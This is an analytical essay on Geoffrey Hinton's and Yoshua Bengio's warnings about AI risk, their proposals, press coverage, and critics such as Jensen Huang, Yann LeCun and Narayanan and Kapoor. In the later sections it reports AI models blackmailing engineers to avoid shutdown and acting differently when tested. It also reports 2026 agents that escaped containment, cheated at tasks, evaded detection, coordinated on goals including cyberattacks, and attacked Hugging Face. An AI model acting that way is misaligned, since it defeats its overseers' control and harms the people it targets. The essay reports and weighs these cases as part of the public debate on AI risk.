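Hinton wants AI companies to spend a much larger share of their computing power on safety research, "like a third". CBS asked all the labs it had mentioned what share they spent, and none gave a number. They said safety was important and they supported regulation in general, but CBS noted that they had mostly opposed the rules lawmakers had proposed. That opposition supports Hinton's complaint about lobbying. The lack of numbers doesn't confirm his claim that the current share is far below a third, though a company with an impressive figure would have had good reason to publish it. In 2023, OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had then secured to research on controlling superintelligence, but it dissolved the team responsible the next year.

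Hinton's views of individual companies are mixed. In February 2025, Google dropped a pledge not to build AI for weapons, and Hinton told CBS he was disappointed that the company had reversed its position on military AI. By late May 2026 he had shifted too, and said he could see a role for AI in military operations, according to NBC News' *‘Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton says Anthropic strayed from its safety-first mission*.

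On One Decision, Hinton said he left Google because he was 75, wanted to retire and kept forgetting things when he programmed. He chose the exact date so that he could speak at a particular meeting. He called the story that he was an honest scientist who had to leave Google to tell the truth "a myth". Google had offered to let him stay, work on safety and say what he liked, but he declined because he thought that anyone who takes a company's money ends up censoring himself. He praised Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, as someone who understands the risks and wants to do something about them, but said that many others in big companies were playing them down in public.

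Hinton criticized Meta and OpenAI over the release of model weights, the numbers a network learns in training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and retrain it for other purposes. He compared them to fissile material, because training a large model costs hundreds of millions of dollars but adapting one for harmful use might cost only a few million. When he spoke to CBS, Meta was already releasing weights and OpenAI had announced plans to do so, which it carried out that August. His argument is strong for misuse, since a company can't recall weights once people have downloaded them. It applies less to takeover, and it doesn't account for what outside researchers learn about safety by studying models whose weights they can examine.

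In April 2025 Hinton called Anthropic the company most concerned with safety, noted that many of OpenAI's safety researchers had moved there, and worried that investors would push it to release products too soon. In May 2026 he told NBC News that competition and money were pulling it away from its original focus. By November Anthropic had sold shares to the public, and he told Kennedy (2026), in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, that it was good that the company at least warned of the dangers. He was not convinced by its argument that it should carry on because China might get there first. This was a change of emphasis, since in 2023 he had dismissed the proposed six-month pause, arguing that China would not stop.

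Hinton asked Kennedy whether someone who cares about safety should join the most careful company and hope it wins, or try to slow everyone down. Bengio had given a firmer answer in October 2026, when he appealed to safety-minded staff to leave the frontier companies, which build the most advanced models. Hinton's own reason for not staying at Google also supports leaving. But Hinton had told One Decision that the only hope was for the people with the most resources to build powerful, benevolent AI that could keep malicious AI under control. Those people are mostly at the frontier companies, and if everyone there who worries about safety resigned, the work would fall to colleagues who worry less. Bengio's appeal makes most sense if departures would slow the companies down, or if their safety teams have too little influence to be worth keeping.

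### "Maternal instincts"

At Ai4, Hinton described an exception to his rule about intelligence and control. He said a baby controls its far more intelligent mother because evolution gave her instincts that make its crying hard to bear. He suggested building something similar into superintelligent AI so that it would keep caring about people after it became more intelligent than them. In his view, such a system would not want to remove the instinct even if it could rewrite its own code, just as most mothers would not choose to stop caring about their children. He admitted he did not know how to build it. Fortune (2025) covered the idea that week, noting his liking for metaphors and recalling the tiger cub.

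LawZero's plan is nearly the opposite. Bengio began by trying to remove goals from AI, whereas Hinton assumes companies will build powerful agents anyway and wants to give them one very strong goal. If that goal were slightly wrong, the AI pursuing it would be too clever for people to correct.

Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist whose collection of labelled images helped start the deep learning boom, told CNN that Hinton had framed the matter wrongly. She wanted "human-centered AI" that preserves people's dignity and agency. She was right that the metaphor has a weakness, because a mother makes nearly all of her baby's decisions. People living under a motherly AI might be safe and well looked after without having much say. Li did not explain how people would keep their agency beside something much more intelligent, which was the problem Hinton was trying to solve.

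LeCun, who usually disagrees with Hinton about risk, was more receptive to the proposal. He called it a simplified version of his own "objective-driven AI", in which designers hardwire a system so that it can act only to complete the objectives people give it, within guardrails such as submission to humans and empathy. He compared these guardrails to the instincts of animals. The two men agree on the aim, but LeCun's version requires engineers to specify an AI's objectives directly, and Hinton's complaint about current neural networks is that engineers can't do this.

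### Approval before release

On 16 September 2026, Hinton spoke at a private briefing that Bernie Sanders convened for senators of both parties. The other speakers included the physicist Max Tegmark and the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra (Stan, 2026, *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*). Afterwards Hinton told reporters that Congress might have only a year left to impose safety measures.

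Hinton told the Atlantic that the argument the senators liked best was a comparison with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether a medicine may go on sale in the United States. He explained it further on a podcast on 6 October. According to a Chinese account of the episode, 虎嗅网's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026), he wants developers to gather evidence that an advanced model is safe and submit it to independent evaluation before release. At present, a company judges its own product, and the public learns about the faults later. Hinton had already asked for mandatory testing on CNN the previous December, although Shibu (2026), in *He Helped Create Modern AI*, presented the proposal as a bold new idea. The new part is that the burden of proof would fall on developers.

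Hinton says regulation should work like a car's steering wheel, not its brakes. The comparison understates the proposal, since a regulator that can refuse approval can also stop a product. It also fits poorly with Kennedy's description of him two months later as firmly in favour of slowing AI down. He had been blunter on One Decision, where he conceded that regulation does get in the way of innovation.

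The comparison with medicines is harder to apply to AI for two reasons. Some AI models behave differently when they recognise a test, which drugs do not. Approval before release also comes too late to prevent an accident during development. Ma describes the rogue agents of 2026 as breaking out of supposedly secure training environments, and a rule about products would not have covered them. The FDA addresses this problem for drugs by requiring companies to get clearance before they first test a new drug on people. An equivalent for AI would have to cover training and internal use, which would intrude much more on how the companies work.

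Constantin (2026) reports in *‘We’re creating alien beings’* that in October Hinton joined 400 scientists in calling for a global body to contain AI, and answered an attack on his predictions by Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive. Fifteen months earlier, Hinton had told Dearlove that a treaty like those on nuclear weapons would not work for AI, because the technology has too many good uses to stop and inspectors would need access to every country's servers. A body that set limits without banning development might avoid the first problem, but its inspectors would still need access to the servers.

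Hinton said it may take a serious incident before governments regulate AI properly, according to TechRadar's *It might be that we would have been better off*. *AI 'godfather' Geoffrey Hinton*, by Robert Booth (2026), reports that he told the Guardian such an incident might be a temporary blackout of financial or power systems in 2026 or 2027. That warning can be checked by the end of 2027, far sooner than his three-decade figure for extinction.

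## How the press used the two scientists, and what critics answered

Most people have learned of Bengio's and Hinton's warnings from short news stories. Reporters decide how to introduce the scientists, whether to call anyone who disagrees, and which caveats to keep.

### Labels and caveats

On the day LawZero opened, Booth described Bengio in TIME as the world's most-cited computer scientist, and Nolan called him an "AI godfather" in Fortune. SiliconANGLE called him an "AI pioneer", as did The Canadian Press, Canada's national news agency, whose stories local papers reprint, in *Yoshua Bengio launches new AI non-profit focused on safer systems* (2025). CBS and Fortune both put "godfather" in their headlines about Hinton's CBS interview that spring, as did the New York television station FOX 5 NY in *'Godfather of AI' issues 'dire' warning about future of humanity* (2025).

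| Story | Label | Critic quoted? | Caveat about the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Booth, on Bengio | "Most-cited computer scientist" | No | Misbehaviour seen almost only in contrived tests |
| Nolan, on Bengio | "Godfather" | No | Partial: "scenario" and "experiment", but also "incidents" |
| SiliconANGLE, on Bengio | "Pioneer" | No | None |
| The Canadian Press, on Bengio | "Pioneer" | No | None |
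| FOX 5 NY, on Hinton | "Godfather" | No | None |

Five stories are too few to represent the coverage as a whole, but they show how easily reporters can omit a qualification. Hinton told CBS that his estimate of 10% to 20% was a "wild guess", but FOX 5 NY wrote that he "projects" it. The station then listed Sundar Pichai, Elon Musk and Sam Altman as people who shared his worries, and nobody who did not. The Canadian Press repeated Bengio's claim that current systems show signs of self-preservation and deception, but its six-sentence report did not mention that most of those signs came from experiments.

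The stories also drew on overlapping sources. Nolan took her quotations from Bengio's blog post and his interviews with the Guardian and the Financial Times, while SiliconANGLE quoted from the Financial Times and Axios. A reader of both would have learned Bengio's views but found no second opinion on whether he was right.

By September 2026 an editor could use the label "AI pioneers" as evidence in itself. Semafor reported in a headline that "top AI pioneers" had reaffirmed Evan Hubinger's warning of human extinction. But one of them, the safety researcher Paul Christiano, had spoken of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control, which people might survive, and Hinton had said only that Hubinger's figure was not unreasonable.

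In November 2026, CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says* still introduced Bengio as the most-cited scientist alive and one of three "godfathers", with Hinton and LeCun. Both labels are accurate, but citations measure how much other researchers use his work, not how well he forecasts. Readers also can't decide whom to believe by trusting the "godfathers", because LeCun thinks the other two are wrong.

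### Whom reporters call

Published counts of who speaks in AI news mostly cover AI in general, not AI risk, and the most detailed one stops at September 2019. The Reuters Institute's *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?* counted how often 114 news outlets had mentioned each of the 150 most-cited AI academics in Britain and the 150 most-cited in the United States. Ten people received 77% of the mentions in Britain, and ten received 70% in the United States. More than half of the academics had no mentions.

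A job or other tie with a company predicted which academics got press attention, but citations did not. The 16% of academics with such ties received 65% of the mentions and only 18% of the citations. The researchers could not tell whether the ties or the attention came first, since companies also like to hire people who are already famous. Journalists said they go back to anyone who speaks well, and some admitted reusing quotations from other outlets, much as happened with LawZero.

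Bengio and Hinton work in Canada, so the sample probably left them out, but both fit the pattern. Hinton spent a decade at Google, and Bengio founded a company, Element AI, that ServiceNow bought for US$230 million in 2020, as SiliconANGLE noted. Neither speaks for a company now, but Bengio has an organisation to fund, and its case is stronger if the companies' current methods are dangerous.

More recent work also finds that industry voices dominate coverage. An analysis of New York Times reporting in early 2024, published by Tech Policy Press, found that 67% of the people quoted worked in commercial technology. The Times tended to present outside experts as sceptics or contrarians, regardless of what they said. Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026), in *Disappointment or hype?*, examined 208 articles from three leading American newspapers in the year to June 2022, before ChatGPT. They found that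 the tone was cautious overall but more positive when developers or vendors were the only people discussing their own tools. A story about LawZero's launch that quotes only Bengio has the same weakness, since he is hopeful about his own AI, though he is pessimistic about other people's.

### The call to prohibit superintelligence

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, one of LawZero's donors, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that the work could be done safely and controllably, and until the public strongly supported it. Hinton and Bengio signed, along with Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon, and Prince Harry and his wife Meghan.

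Harry and Meghan were better news than the two scientists. The Guardian's headline had the couple joining "AI pioneers", which drew on Hinton and Bengio's authority without naming them. That was a reasonable use of the scientists, since a duke's signature isn't evidence of whether superintelligence is dangerous. But it hid the more interesting fact that Hinton had changed his position. In 2023 he had dismissed a six-month pause because China would not stop, and now he was backing a ban with no end date. The pause would have halted work on the next ordinary models, while the ban covers only AI far beyond human ability, but his objection about China applies to both.

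### "Enough predictions"

In September 2026 the journalist Ezra Klein asked Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, about Hinton's estimate of 10% to 20%. According to *Enough predictions* (Scribner 2026), Huang replied that the number was "not grounded on science" and that coming from a scientist did not make it scientific. He called such predictions hurtful because they might scare young people away from college, and said the people who make them have a "literally horrible" record.

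Huang was right that the number has no scientific basis. Hinton had already told CNN a month earlier that such estimates were a wild guess, because there was too little evidence to calculate a precise one. It was also unclear which event the estimate referred to. Scribner described the 10% to 20% as the chance that AI causes societal collapse, while Constantin described it as the chance that AI wipes out humanity.

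The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor had put the objection more carefully in a 2024 essay. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash from past crashes, and an engineer can estimate the chance of a reactor failure from a model of its parts. Human extinction by AI has no past cases and no accepted model, so any estimate of its probability rests only on personal judgement. They argued that governments should not base policy on such estimates.

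Hinton answered Huang in the Guardian in October. He said he was only pointing to a serious risk, not predicting anything specific, and that nobody would board a bus if told it had a 10% chance of crashing. The example assumes the 10% figure, which Huang disputed. It works better without the number. Passengers who hear that several mechanics are worried about the brakes, and that nobody has inspected them, have good reason to wait. But they also have to weigh what they lose by not travelling, and Huang, who thinks AI will create jobs and benefit society broadly, would say they lose a great deal.

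Huang sells the chips that AI companies use to train their models, so he has an obvious interest in keeping the public calm about AI. He offered no research of his own to support the claim about frightened students. Yet in the same interview he said that laboratories that cannot control their AI should not release it, which is close to Hinton's proposal to make developers prove safety first. The two men disagree more about the size of the danger and who should bear the burden of proof than about whether to sell an AI that nobody can control.

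### The radiologists

Huang also said that all of Hinton's predictions had been wrong. The usual example is from 2016, when Hinton told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. He said it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would outperform them within five years, though he added that it might take ten.

Both deadlines have passed, and hospitals still hire radiologists. In May 2025 the New York Times reported that the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, had more than 400 of them, 55% more than at the time of the forecast. Hinton told the paper that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. He thought he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

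That defence is partly fair. Software did become good at finding particular diseases in particular kinds of scan, and the Mayo Clinic uses a lot of it. But his advice was about training people, and it proved wrong because radiologists also advise other doctors, talk to patients and carry out procedures. Demand for scans also grew. Hinton now excludes medical care from his forecasts of job losses.

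The mistake is a good reason to discount his dates, especially for how soon AI will change a profession. It is a weaker reason to doubt his argument about takeover, which does not depend on how fast hospitals buy software. He has also underestimated AI, which he says has progressed faster than he expected. "All" is false, because for decades Hinton predicted that neural networks would work, when most of his field had given up on them, and Huang's company now makes its fortune from their success.

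### The godfather who disagrees

LeCun shared the Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton but rejects their warnings. In 2024 he told the Wall Street Journal that talk of AI threatening humanity was "complete B.S." and that existing models were less intelligent than a house cat. He argues that language models lack a proper understanding of the physical world and cannot plan, so they will not lead to superintelligence. He also denies that intelligence brings a desire to dominate.

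Hinton rejected this view in an interview at a conference in July 2025. According to Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025), he argued that language models were already doing worrying things, such as trying to blackmail engineers to avoid being shut down. He put the chance of catastrophic harm within 20 years at 20%. His other estimates covered different events and time spans.

LeCun's claim about planning looks weaker after the 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which took more planning and coordination than a cat is capable of. His point about domination is harder to dismiss, because nobody has shown that a capable system will seek power for its own sake. But Hinton and Bengio's argument does not depend on that, since they argue that a system would seek control as a means to other goals.

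Three famous men are a poor sample of expert opinion. In one survey of machine learning researchers, the median respondent gave a 5% chance that human-level AI would lead to an outcome such as human extinction, according to *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). By that measure, Hinton is more worried than most of his colleagues and LeCun is less worried. The survey answers are still guesses, but they make it hard to dismiss the worry as a personal eccentricity.

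### From staged tests to incidents

The blackmail test that Hinton used against LeCun gave the model little choice. Booth's caveat was therefore the best objection to the warnings of 2025. If AI systems misbehave only when researchers leave them few alternatives, the danger may be a product of the research.

The events of 2026 weakened that objection a good deal. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, published that September, Bengio described agents that had escaped containment to cheat at their tasks and had tried to avoid detection. Some had coordinated on goals nobody gave them, including cyberattacks. He said a person who did some of these things would have committed a crime.

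As in 2025, Bengio traces this to imitation of people and training by reward. The people who rate a model's behaviour can be flattered or deceived, so training on their approval may reward a model for appearing to behave well. After training, the system keeps acting as if it were still being rewarded. Agents with overlapping goals can do better by communicating, which would explain the coordination. Bengio adds that words like "seek" and "try" are shorthand for all this, as when people say a plant seeks sunlight, and imply nothing about consciousness.

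He concludes from this that the misbehaviour could become more severe as models improve, because a more capable system is better at searching for ways to reach its goals. To test this prediction, researchers would need to compare how often models of different ability misbehave per task and how serious the results are. Simple counts of incidents are not enough, because companies now run far more agents with far more access than in 2025, and incidents would multiply even if each agent were no worse than before.

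Some of that information might come from a global body that Bengio and Hinton called for in October 2026, in a letter with about 400 scientists. According to Constantin, the body would write rules for containing AI models capable of hacking and log each failure. Outsiders now depend heavily on the companies' own accounts. Part of the old objection also still holds after the incidents. OpenAI's agents were exceeding an assignment that was already dangerous, so their attack is weak evidence of what they would do with a harmless one.

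### AI as an ordinary technology

Narayanan and Kapoor offered a different reason for calm in their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They compared AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades. A laboratory can invent a method quickly, but companies then have to build products with it, and organisations have to change how they work before they gain much. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because owners first had to redesign their buildings around the motors. In medicine and other fields where mistakes can kill, caution and regulation slow adoption further.

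The radiologists are a good example of this, and the argument is a strong reply to Hinton's forecasts of mass unemployment. Narayanan and Kapoor extend it to loss of control. They think people will have time to notice and fix failures using methods that already work for other technology, such as audits, monitoring and limits on what a system can access. They oppose keeping powerful AI in a few hands because that would concentrate power and create a single point of failure.

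But slow adoption protects people only from systems that have to be adopted to do harm. An agent inside a laboratory can do harm without being adopted if it can reach the internet, and OpenAI's experiment involved Hugging Face without its agreement. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that this was a familiar kind of security failure and that the world coped with it. Whether the world can cope as easily with the next one depends on how quickly AI improves compared with the defences, and the history of electricity is little help in predicting that. Bengio shares their fear of concentrated power, but he wants many governments and institutions to oversee strong AI, while they want many people to have it.

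### Extinction and present harms

In *The AI Con* (2025), the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue that the people who fear superintelligence and the people who sell it both tell the public that the technology is enormously powerful. Meanwhile, companies use people's work without permission, pay workers badly to clean up training data, and sell systems that discriminate. In Bender and Hanna's view, each headline about extinction helps the companies, because a regulator preparing for a future superintelligence may leave today's products alone.

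Nature's editors had made a similar complaint in 2023. In a passage that *Big bang, low bar* quotes, they called "fearmongering narratives about existential risks" unconstructive and asked for serious discussion of actual risks.

Hoes and Gilardi tested whether reading about existential risk distracts people from AI's present harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, most of them in the United States and the rest in Britain. One group read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another read about present harms, and a third read about benefits. A control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that only the content would differ. Everyone then rated what AI could cause, and in the later experiments they also rated how likely and how serious each outcome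 was.

The extinction headlines slightly raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently lower concern about bias, misinformation or lost jobs, which people rated as more likely than catastrophe whatever they had read. One result suggested that the headlines might distract people from present harms. In the second experiment, they cut the perceived impact of those harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, but this just missed the usual threshold for significance after a correction for the number of tests, and the effect disappeared in the third and largest experiment.

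This experiment is good evidence against the simplest version of the distraction argument. Readers can worry about two things at once and report both on a rating scale, but Bender and Hanna's complaint is also about legislators, funders and editors, who have limited time and money and must choose. An experiment on readers cannot settle that. Someone would have to trace what parliaments and grantmakers dropped when they took up extinction risk, and whether they would otherwise have acted on present harms.

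### Whether warnings change minds

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and found that those about extinction did worst in every demographic group. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to get people to act. In a separate survey of about 10,000 people in five countries in June 2025, respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. Only 31% were confident that AI would benefit humanity.

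Trippenbach and colleagues work for organisations that campaign or advise on such issues. They believe the extinction risk is real and want stricter rules, so they had no motive to find that talk of extinction fails, although they do recommend a strategy of their own. Their explanation is less certain than their result. They suggest that people reject reminders of death, but Many Labs 4, a large replication project, failed to reproduce a standard experiment behind that theory.

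They also found that few people searched the internet for "AI extinction", even after the 2023 statement that Hinton and Bengio signed. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when newspapers reported on suicides linked to chatbots. People can worry without searching, and about 60% in various polls said loss of control concerned them. That share held steady through years of prominent warnings, which suggests the warnings did not raise it much.

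A poll released with the superintelligence statement looks more favourable to the two men, with 64% of American adults saying that superhuman AI should wait until it was proven safe or never be built, and 5% supporting fast, unregulated development. The Future of Life Institute commissioned it for its own campaign, and a single poll cannot show that anyone changed their mind. Hoes and Gilardi did not test the effect of fame either, since their headlines varied the danger but not the speaker. Researchers would have to show people the same warning with and without the famous name before crediting Hinton or Bengio with a shift in opinion.
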